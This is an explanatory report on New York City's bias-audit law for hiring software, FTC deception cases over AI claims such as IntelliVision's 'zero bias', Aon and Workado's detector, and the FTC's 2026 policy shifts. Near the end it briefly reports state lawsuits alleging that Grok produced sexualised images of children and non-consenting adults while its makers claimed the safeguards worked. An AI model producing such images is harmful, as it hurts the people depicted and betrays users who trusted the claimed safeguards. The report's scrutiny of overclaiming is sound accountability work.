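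Missing data matters most for small groups. DCWP's rule includes another hypothetical audit, with 41 Native American applicants and 250 people of unknown sex or race. The published ratio for Native Americans is 0.85. If all 250 were Native American, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.78 by the same method. It is very unlikely that all 250 would belong to such a small group, but even 20 could change the ratio a great deal.

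### Scores above the median

Many tools score applicants but leave the employer to choose a cutoff, so the auditor has no selection rate to measure. The city's rule instead uses a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median. Warden's audit of Endorsed used this measure.

Giulio Filippi and colleagues, who work for the audit company Holistic AI, argued in 2023 that the measure can miss bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Both groups have a scoring rate of 50%, so the published audit would show perfect equality, with an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men and 4 are women, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.25 for the actual decision.

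Measuring the gap at the median can also overstate it. A tool with a large gap at the median may have almost none at the cutoff if an employer rejects only the lowest-scoring tenth of applicants.

Filippi and colleagues at Holistic AI proposed alternative measures that take more account of cutoffs. The company sells these audits, so its staff had no obvious reason to criticize the standard measure, although an auditor may also benefit from more elaborate requirements. Gerchick and colleagues, who do not sell audits, reach a similar conclusion and recommend measuring disparities at every point in the score range. Some auditors already do more than the minimum. DCI Consulting Group's audit of HireVue tools at Burlington, a retailer, grouped candidates into three tiers and reported results for the top tier alone and for the top two combined.

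### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one kind of job. The reports came from 31 organisations and 11 auditors. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which campaigns against discriminatory hiring software and brought the 2025 complaint about HireVue, but the team published its data and code, so others can check its analysis for bias.

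The team found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That is less alarming than it sounds, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, many for small groups. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible. If an audit has 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will.

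Gerchick and colleagues counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both together as separate sets of results, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of sets. None of the breakdowns by sex alone had one. In 41% of the cases below 0.8, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern. These figures do not establish that any particular tool discriminates unlawfully, but they are a reason for buyers to look at the whole table of results, since a vendor could truthfully quote the ratio for women and leave out a low one for Black men.

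Sex or race was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. In several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Given the lower limits described above, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This fell to 28% under the milder assumption that applicants of unknown sex or race had a similar mix of sexes and races to the rest.

Each percentage is the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 in an unfavourable case, including those already below it. Neither estimates how many tools have a disparity. Gerchick and colleagues call their limits "demonstrative" and accept that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing people. But they doubt the milder assumption too, because people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it. An auditor could learn more by calculating how often applicants of unknown sex or race advanced. If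 those applicants advanced much less often than everyone else, the published ratios would deserve less trust.

Auditors may use test data, which does not come from real use of the tool, if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used historical data, and the team could not tell which the remaining 9% used. In at least one audit, the test scores came from a standard random-number function. Given enough applicants, random scores produce a ratio close to 1 for every group, so the audit would have shown almost no disparity even if the real tool rejected every woman. An audit of HackerRank's image-analysis tool also used test data and found the same selection rate for every group. That could be a true result, but readers cannot tell whether real applicants would fare equally.

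The rule lets auditors combine data from many employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI carried out all of these audits and most likely used the same pooled analysis for several clients, which the rule permits. An applicant to JetBlue would learn little about JetBlue from such an audit. If one employer interviews the top half of applicants and another the top twentieth, pooling can hide a large disparity at the second.

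In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate. Most of these audits were DCI's, and DCI explained that its way of combining data sometimes led it to compare groups with a group that didn't have the highest rate. One other audit chose its comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2% of the sample. The choice of comparison group can affect whether a tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule. If three groups have rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio is 0.70 when compared with the first group but 0.84 when compared with the second.

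The law also requires employers to publish the date they began using a tool, but the team could not find it for 86% of the audits. Some selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants listed beside them. The team found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. An employer that had stopped using its tool would not need another audit, but some employers had posted the new audit at the old web address, which erased the earlier results.

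### How auditors and vendors described the results

Although the city sets no pass mark, some auditors announced that tools had passed. The auditor BABL AI gave "passed" verdicts on several of its standards in audits of Eightfold's candidate-matching software, even though these audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that recorded a failure. BABL AI may have failed some clients, since those clients would have good reason not to publish their audits, but readers cannot tell from the published verdicts how hard it is to pass.

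In 2024 Warden AI, which also audited Endorsed and Whippy, produced a dashboard for Beamery, another recruiting-software company. The dashboard marked results green, yellow or red, and all of those for Beamery's tool were green, or "clear". The audit used only test data, so the green results, like Warden's certificate for Whippy, did not show how an employer's real applicants fared.

Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". Gerchick and colleagues found that the public version of this audit did not give the number of applicants in each group or mention whether any demographic data was missing. Even a complete Local Law 144 audit could not have supported the claim, because the required test covers only sex and race, and nearly every audit in the collection tested for nothing else.

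The city made this possible by asking for figures without saying what conclusions an auditor may draw from them. Gerchick and colleagues think auditors should give a verdict because most job applicants cannot interpret a table of ratios, but only under published guidelines that connect the verdict to the results. For example, a guideline could forbid a "pass" when the calculation leaves out more than a certain share of applicants.

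### Why so few employers published an audit

The 116 audits cover only a small part of the market. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

In an earlier, more systematic study, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

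The students found no audit report for 373 employers, but Wright and colleagues explain why these employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer without an audit may not use hiring software, may have concluded that the law does not apply to its software, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. Other employers may have posted a report that the students did not find, or obtained an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. The paper calls this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

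The employer's discretion comes from the rule's definition of a covered tool. If two companies use the same software, but one gives its score slightly more weight than the interview and the other gives it slightly less, only the first needs an audit. An outsider cannot see the weights, and a manager who reads the score before conducting the interview may not know them either. *Auditing the Audits* cites earlier research by Groves and colleagues that found industry lobbying had helped shape this definition.

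Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are exempt. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and the law offers no protection in return. If it publishes nothing, it risks a modest fine, and only if DCWP finds out and disagrees about whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues point out that this also affects the published results. If employers with poor figures tend not to publish, the 96% of ratios above 0.8 are weak evidence about hiring software in general.

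Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers responded to the law by giving up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software, since no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human interviewers.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

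DCWP chose to rely mainly on complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that it had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue with an "education-first approach".

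Six months later the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. One of its tests helps explain the lack of complaints. Staff called 311, the city's general helpline, posing as members of the public with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. Even with a perfect helpline, applicants could complain only if they knew or suspected that software had assessed them, and an employer that ignores the law does not tell them.

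DCWP had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The Comptroller's figure counts possible violations, not companies, and nobody has established how many of them were real. The 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so they were among the minority that had made some effort to comply. The comparison is good evidence that DCWP's checks were weak, but not of how common violations are among employers that published no audits.

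DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and cited its limited resources. That defence is at least partly circular, because an agency that waits for complaints and does not receive them will see little evidence of non-compliance. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better case tracking, closer reviews of audits and more use of the technology office's expertise. It also agreed to monitor whether companies renew their audits each year and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their software.

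But DCWP declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had identified, though it left open the option of looking at some of them. These refusals matter more than most of the promises, since employers that publish no audit are the least likely to attract a complaint.

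Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so benefits when employers expect tougher enforcement. Their account still agrees with DLA Piper's and with Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) on the main findings. The sources disagree about whether DCWP may investigate on its own initiative. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not allow it, whereas the Comptroller concluded that the agency may do so but rarely does. If the Comptroller is right, DCWP could enforce the law more actively without the council amending it.

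### What changed in 2026

Employers' basic duties stayed the same. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation still described them as an annual audit, a published summary and a notice to candidates. The council passed a related measure, City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which became law in January. It orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, and does not change private employers' duties.

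The larger change was at DCWP, where Sam Levine, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, became commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the agency more money and staff. It also gained a research and analytics division, which could help with the lack of expertise Mayuga had described. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

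WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert dated 17 November, predicts more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities, alongside personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. But law firms profit when clients worry about enforcement, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. Timko and Schmidt say the Comptroller found such actions to be rare. A published case against an employer that had wrongly decided it was exempt would do more than any alert to change how other employers read the definition.

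### Rules in other states

Illinois and Connecticut have chosen not to require bias audits. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation to use AI in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory. It also bans using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics, and requires employers to notify employees when they use AI. The Washington Legal Foundation reports that, as of June, the state had postponed the detailed rules on notices.

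Connecticut's law, known as SB5, takes effect on 1 October 2027. Employers will have to tell applicants and employees the name and purpose of a tool, what personal data it analyses and where that data comes from. An employer accused of discrimination will not be able to defend itself by saying that software made the decision, but a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias.

California is paying closer attention as well, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

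An employer can comply with New York City's Local Law 144 even if its audit result is terrible, as long as it publishes the result. Illinois does not require publication but makes employers liable if the tool discriminates. This addresses the harm directly, but applicants have the difficult job of proving discrimination without data. Combining the two approaches would be stronger than either alone, because published impact ratios would help people enforce the ban. Connecticut's treatment of testing gives employers a reason to look for bias, which New York City's law does not, but it may also tempt employers that hope to impress a court to commission the easiest test.

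### The case that the law achieved something

Most of what outsiders know about the weaknesses of bias audits comes from documents that employers published because of Local Law 144. ORCAA's 2020 report on HireVue gave no real pass rates, but three years later several employers were publishing them for HireVue's tools by sex, by race and by the two combined, with the number of applicants in each group. Researchers could find the serious flaws in these figures only because employers had made them public.

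More than half of the audits contained a ratio below 0.8, a result that a company would be unlikely to advertise. The law weakened sellers' control over which results buyers see, at least where employers complied. It also helped create a market for auditors, and lawmakers in Connecticut borrowed from it. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* called the law "a first-in-the-nation" effort to regulate such tools. Later laws can avoid the faults to be expected in a first attempt.

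Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. The law was supposed to help applicants avoid biased employers and give employers a reason to choose fairer software. But applicants cannot identify those employers if they cannot find the audits or if the figures come from other companies, and those who need work may apply regardless.

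Several of the remedies Gerchick and colleagues propose would cost little. The city could keep every audit in one public archive, so that employers could not overwrite old results. It could require auditors to report how applicants of unknown sex or race fared, and to explain how they combined data from different employers. It could also require employers to register an audit before using a covered tool. Registration would make expired audits easier to spot, but the city would still miss employers that had decided their tools were exempt. To find them, it would need to change the definition of a covered tool or check employers' decisions itself, for instance by asking vendors for lists of their New York customers and asking those customers how much weight they give the scores.

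## IntelliVision's claim of zero bias and the FTC's demand for evidence

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", governs how vendors describe bias-audit results in advertising. New York City's Local Law 144 makes employers publish those results but doesn't control how vendors describe them. In December 2024 the FTC applied Section 5 to IntelliVision, which had advertised facial recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias".

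### What makes a claim deceptive

The FTC (1983) told Congress, in a letter its commissioners still cite, that a claim or omission is deceptive if it meets three conditions.

1. It is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to show that it actually misled anyone.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. If the seller is addressing a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.
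3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, since companies advertise what they think customers care about.

A seller whose claim has several reasonable meanings is liable if one of them is false. It is not liable for foolish readings (the FTC's example is a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark) or for boasts that nobody takes seriously. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, so a vendor that advertises "unbiased hiring" could not count on a disclaimer at the back of its auditor's report. But the FTC also considers the audience, which might help such a vendor. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so a company that sells to banks could argue that compliance officers know not to take "unbiased" literally.

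The law also requires substantiation, which means an advertiser must have evidence for an objective claim before making it. In a 1984 policy statement, the FTC reasoned that anyone who makes such a claim implies they have a reasonable basis for it. An advertiser without that basis has broken the law, even if the claim later proves true. Evidence gathered afterwards can persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but it does not undo the violation.

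The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the claim. If an ad says "tests prove" something, the advertiser needs tests that do so. When an ad doesn't specify its evidence, the FTC weighs factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. Approval from an industry's self-regulation body does not automatically protect a company, and a certificate from an auditor the company hired is unlikely to offer more protection.

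### What a consent order can and cannot do

A company under investigation may settle by accepting a consent order, usually without admitting or denying the allegations. No court decides whether the allegations are true. The FTC takes public comments for 30 days and then votes on whether to make the order final. Each violation of a final order can cost the company up to $51,744, according to the FTC's announcement of the IntelliVision case. The order doesn't bind competitors, but they can learn from the complaint what the agency objects to.

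The FTC can obtain money through a settlement if the company agrees to pay. Without a settlement, the agency has difficulty obtaining money in a case brought only under the FTC Act. *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), a client alert from the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the agency would first have to win a final order in its own administrative proceeding and then sue in federal court. A company can therefore settle without paying anything, even after making a false claim for years.

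### What IntelliVision advertised

IntelliVision, of San Jose, California, sells facial recognition software to equipment makers and other large customers. Its parent company built the software into a home security system and a smart-home touch panel, which residents unlock by showing their faces. The FTC's *Complaint* covers marketing that began in late 2018.

| What IntelliVision claimed | What the FTC alleged |
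|---|---|
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | The company had no testing to support this, and error rates in government tests differed by sex and region of birth |
| Training on "millions of faces" | It had used images of about 100,000 people, plus altered versions of them |
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | By one main measure, it was outside the top 100 in government tests |
| Anti-spoofing that "ensures the system cannot be fooled by a photo or video image" | Its testing could not support a claim with no exceptions |

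The government tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs face recognition software from many companies on the same images and publishes the results. NIST counts false matches, where the software takes two people for the same person, and false non-matches, where it fails to match two images of the same person. On a front door, the first error could let in a stranger and the second locks out a resident. NIST has found that many companies' algorithms produce more false matches for women than for men, and more for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa than for Eastern Europeans, which would make a face recognition lock less secure for those groups.

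IntelliVision submitted its software to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so buyers could have found evidence against its claims on a public website for much of the time it was making them. The software ranked better on other measures. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, from the trade press, reports that an algorithm from 2022 placed 74th and 95th in two categories of a different NIST test, in which software searches for a face among many. Those rankings are respectable, but they don't support a claim to be among the best.

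IntelliVision's claim about its training data, "millions of faces from datasets from around the world", shows how writing "faces" instead of "images" can make a claim false. If a developer makes 20 altered versions of each of 100,000 people's pictures, with different lighting or angles, it has two million images but still only 100,000 faces. The altered pictures can teach software to cope with shadows, but not about people missing from the data, which is what a buyer worried about racial bias would want from millions of faces. IntelliVision's website also mentioned "millions of images", and the FTC did not allege that this wording was false.

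In its three counts, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision's claims about accuracy and training were false or misleading. It alleged that the claims about bias and spoofing were false or misleading, or that IntelliVision lacked evidence for them at the time. Alleging a lack of evidence let the FTC challenge "zero bias" without having to prove how biased the software was.

### The testing the order requires

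IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid nothing. The FTC received no public comments and made the order final in January 2025 by a vote of 5–0.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy, its performance for different groups or its ability to detect spoofing. The company also may not claim that the software is accurate, effective or unbiased unless it already has "competent and reliable testing" to support the claim. Qualified people must carry out and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept.

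The company must document the dates, methods and results of its tests, including how many images it used, how it altered those images and how many different people they showed. It must also record anything that "calls into question or contradicts the results", and keep that evidence for five years after it last makes the claim. FTC staff may pose as customers to check what the company tells buyers. The order lasts for 20 years.

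The order does not require IntelliVision to make the software less biased, publish the tests, or hire an outside tester. The company also does not have to tell existing customers that its earlier claims lacked support, although some of them may have chosen the software because of those claims. The order would let the company sell a mediocre product as long as the advertising was honest. This is consistent with the purpose of Section 5, which sets no fairness standard for face recognition software. New York City likewise sets no pass mark for hiring software.

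### Why "zero bias" could hardly be substantiated

Better testing would probably not have substantiated the claim, because "bias" has several meanings and some of them conflict. Suppose an employer uses a test to select applicants from two groups of 1,000. In both groups, the test wrongly rejects 10% of the people who could do the job and wrongly selects 10% of those who couldn't.

| | Group A | Group B |
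|---|---|---|
| Could do the job | 500 | 200 |
| Could do the job, and selected | 450 | 180 |
| Could not do the job, but selected | 50 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 26% |
| Share of those selected who could do the job | 90% | 69% |

A vendor could call this test unbiased, since it makes mistakes equally often in both groups. A bias auditor in New York City would report an impact ratio of 0.52, far below four-fifths. To reach 0.8, the employer would have to select 400 people from group B. Only 200 of them could do the job, so at least 200 of the other 800 would have to be selected wrongly, an error rate of 25% instead of 10%. As long as the groups differ in this way, making the test fairer by one measure makes it less fair by another. (Whether they really differ is often part of the dispute.)

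Face recognition software has a similar trade-off between false matches and false rejections. A vendor can reduce false matches for women by requiring a closer resemblance before the software accepts a woman's face, but the software will then lock more women out of their homes. Changing this setting cannot reduce both errors at once, though better software could.

Andrew Ferguson, then a Republican commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted for the settlement and addressed this problem in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). He declined to define bias as unequal error rates, writing that other definitions might consider what the developers intended, how carefully they tried to avoid disparities, or whether a disparity reflects a real difference in the world. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, the company had to substantiate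 "all reasonable interpretations". One of these was equal error rates, which the software did not have.

Sellers can easily avoid having to defend meanings they never intended by naming the specific measure in their claim. For example, a vendor that advertises equal false-match rates for men and women needs evidence only about those rates.

Zero bias is also hard to demonstrate because every test uses a limited sample. Suppose software makes one false match in 10,000 comparisons of men and three in 10,000 comparisons of women. A tester who runs 2,000 comparisons for each sex has a 45% chance of seeing no errors. The vendor could then accurately report that the test found no difference, even though the software falsely matches women three times as often.

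A larger sample reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. If software fails to recognise exactly 1% of men and 1% of women in 10,000 attempts each, the true rates could still plausibly differ by almost 0.3 percentage points in either direction. A claim about "all ethnicities" would also require testing enough people from every ethnic group. At most, testing can show that the difference between named groups on a named measure is probably smaller than a stated amount, which is still useful to a careful buyer.

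Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau at the time and now enforces New York City's bias-audit law, said companies should not be "touting bias-free artificial intelligence systems unless they can back those claims up". By the reasoning above, almost no company can back up such a claim without defining "bias-free".

### Aon's "bias-free" hiring tests

Six months before the IntelliVision settlement, the ACLU asked the FTC to act against Aon, a much larger professional services firm, over similar claims. Aon reports giving more than 30 million assessments a year to job applicants and employees in 90 countries. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) quotes Aon web pages that describe assessments as "bias-free" and "scientifically proven not to have bias for or against any groups of applicants", with "no adverse impact". Aon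 also told applicants in a guide that there was "no possibility of bias" in an online assessment.

The complaint concerns three products. ADEPT-15 is a personality test that asks people to choose between pairs of statements. The ACLU alleges that it disadvantages autistic people and people with depression or anxiety, because it scores traits closely tied to those conditions. An autistic applicant represented by the ACLU remembered the statement "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face". Clinical screening questionnaires for autism contain very similar items. Aon's "Positivity" scale measures how happy, optimistic and resilient someone is, which overlaps with the symptoms of depression. The second product, vidAssess-AI, scores video interviews and builds on ADEPT-15, so the ACLU alleges that it has the same problem.

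The third, gridChallenge, is a puzzle-like test of mental ability. Legal Dive reports that the ACLU cites Aon's own research on the test, in which Asian, Black, Hispanic and multiracial people scored lower on average than white people, with the largest gap for Black people.

None of this has been through a hearing. The similarity between the questionnaires makes the disability allegation plausible, but proving it would require the scores of autistic and other applicants, and evidence about whether the traits matter for the job. Aon has described a case study in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to others. That counts in its favour, though combining all disabilities could hide a low pass rate for autistic people, and some applicants do not report their disability. The gridChallenge figures are harder to reconcile with "no adverse impact", because a gap in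 average scores usually produces a gap in pass rates.

The phrase "scientifically proven" could cause Aon particular trouble, because the FTC's substantiation policy requires a company that advertises scientific proof to have it. A plain claim of fairness might need less evidence.

The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint, but it rarely announces substantiation investigations before they are complete, so little can be inferred from its silence. When the ACLU wrote to the FTC in May 2024, it also had discrimination charges pending against Aon and an employer with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

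### FTC policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the agency set aside its year-old order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The order had banned Rytr from offering a tool for writing customer reviews, on the theory that subscribers could use it to produce fake ones.

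The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that Rytr had not broken the law. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, for instance if it supplies them with false advertising, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows that a customer will use its product to break the law. The original complaint fitted none of these cases and did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with the tool. By then the FTC had only two of its five commissioners, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), and both voted for the reversal.

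The decision has little direct bearing on overclaiming. The FTC had accused Rytr of selling a tool that its customers might misuse, not of exaggerating what the tool could do. In the same document, the commissioners promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". Ferguson had made this distinction a year earlier, when he voted against the Rytr order and for the IntelliVision one.

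In May 2026 the FTC announced settlements with CMG Media Corporation and two smaller marketing firms. It alleged that they had sold small businesses an AI service called "Active Listening", which supposedly collected conversations from people's smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the service did not collect any conversations, and the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. They agreed to pay $930,000, which the agency intends to give to their customers.

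The case matters here because the customers were businesses, as are nearly all buyers of explainability tools and bias audits. DLA Piper counts it as the FTC's thirteenth case since 2024 over exaggerated claims about AI, and finds that seven of the last eight involved marketing to businesses. It was also a much easier case than IntelliVision's, because proving that a product does not exist doesn't require a theory of fairness.

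The FTC's most disputed step came on 1 July 2026, when it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI (FTC, 2026). As summarised in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC argues that AI companies lead people to believe their systems aim for accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may be deceiving them. Mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally do not count as deception, and a company can protect itself by disclosing the goal prominently.

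Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* lists undisclosed "equity" goals among the FTC's examples of steering. Obeying a state law would not be a defence. The agency singles out Colorado's AI law, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems, and suggests that federal law overrides such a law where the two conflict.

How the proposal would affect a vendor that reduces bias would depend largely on what the vendor tells customers. If it openly sells lenders a less discriminatory credit model, it has disclosed its goal, and customers would be accepting some loss of accuracy. But it could have a problem if it advertises only accuracy and doesn't mention that it narrows the gap between groups.

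### Retreat or refinement

Civil rights and consumer groups see the new policy as a retreat, and possibly worse. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that attempts to correct bias make AI less accurate and deceive consumers. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations asked the agency to withdraw the proposal (*AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200*, 2026). The law firm ZwillGen also objected, arguing in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

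ZwillGen's second point is strong because "accurate" is nearly as ambiguous as "biased". If a hiring model accurately predicts the ratings of managers who underrate women, correcting for this would make the model worse at predicting ratings but better at identifying good employees. In 2024, Ferguson recognized that people mean different things by "bias" and held the seller responsible for the ambiguity. The proposal would be easier to defend if it treated "accuracy" with the same care.

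*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), written for the law firm Holland & Knight, argues that the FTC has refined its approach, which it calls "narrower – but not passive". The agency no longer punishes companies for tools that somebody might misuse, but it still acts against false or unsupported claims. As evidence, DiResta cites the "Active Listening" settlements, two cases about promised earnings, and the order against Workado over the accuracy of its AI-text detector.

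He is right about most advertising. The policies on deception and substantiation are four decades old and remain in force, and a vendor that invents an accuracy figure still runs a real risk. But none of the recent enforcement actions he describes concerns a claim about fairness. The Rytr decision would not prevent the FTC from bringing another case like IntelliVision's, and the FTC's own chairman wrote the best short argument for bringing one. The critics reasonably suspect that the agency has lost interest in such cases, though their evidence so far is the proposal and the absence of new cases. The advertising part of the ACLU's complaint about Aon would be a good test. The other part, which alleges that selling discriminatory tests is itself unfair, would probably persuade the present commissioners less.

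### Safety claims by AI developers

Companies that develop AI models also face questions about how they describe their products' safety. The FTC opened inquiries in 2026, and some states have sued. On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia announced lawsuits against SpaceX and related companies over the chatbot Grok (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards worked while Grok was producing sexualised images of children and non-consenting adults. Oregon's evidence includes the companies' terms of service and a model card, the technical document published with a model. A spokesperson said the companies act against accounts that try to defeat the safeguards. Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia up to $2,500. Both states could therefore win penalties for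 a first offence, which the FTC could not do in IntelliVision's case.

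## Advertised error rates at Workado and Pieces Technologies

Regulators challenged the error rates advertised by Workado and Pieces Technologies. Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, claimed 98.3% accuracy. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital records, claimed fewer than one serious error in 100,000. IntelliVision's "zero bias" was hard to test partly because the company had not defined bias. An error rate looks easier to check because it should come from a count of errors.

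### Workado's 98%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, began offering a detector on its website in November 2022. Visitors could paste in a text and see which sentences looked AI-written. From September 2023 to August 2024 the company also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. It advertised that the detector could tell "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a text came from a person or from AI, including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also advertised that the detector's training data included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. On one page it presented false alarms as a strength, claiming that the detector "will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic".

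According to the FTC's complaint, Workado's detector used a free model from an undergraduate thesis in Norway on detecting machine-written academic text. The students, not Workado, had built the model and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and nothing written by Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

According to the students' page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the model classified 98.2% of research abstracts correctly. That is almost exactly the figure Workado advertised, and the FTC did not dispute it. The FTC objected that Workado used a result for research abstracts to sell a detector for marketing copy and other everyday writing, without ever testing it on such writing.

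The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. At best, it correctly classified 74.5% of a mixture of human and AI writing, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. On the same page, they offered a related model trained on Wikipedia introductions, which scored 99.8% on that kind of text. If Workado had used that model, which was free, its claim about Wikipedia would have been true, but it would still have needed to test the model on marketing copy.

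### What the 53% measured

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said independent testing had found the product only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection bureau, said it "did no better than a coin toss".

The complaint alleges something slightly different. The 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, and does not measure how often it flagged human writing. A coin toss would also flag half of the human-written texts as AI-written, so the distinction matters a great deal to anyone the detector accuses. The testers were independent of Workado, but they had developed the model themselves, and they tested the model rather than Workado's finished product. The advertisement still overstated the detector's accuracy, since 74.5% is also far below 98.3%.

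Suppose an editor runs 1,000 texts through a detector, and 100 of them are AI-written. The editor needs to know how many of the flagged texts really are AI-written, which depends on both the detector and the base rate (how common AI writing is).

| Detector's performance | AI texts flagged, of 100 | Human texts flagged, of 900 | Share of flagged texts that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% right on both kinds | 98 | 18 | 84% |
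| 53% right on both kinds | 53 | 423 | 11% |
| Estimated from the complaint's figures for non-academic text | 53 | 38 | 58% |
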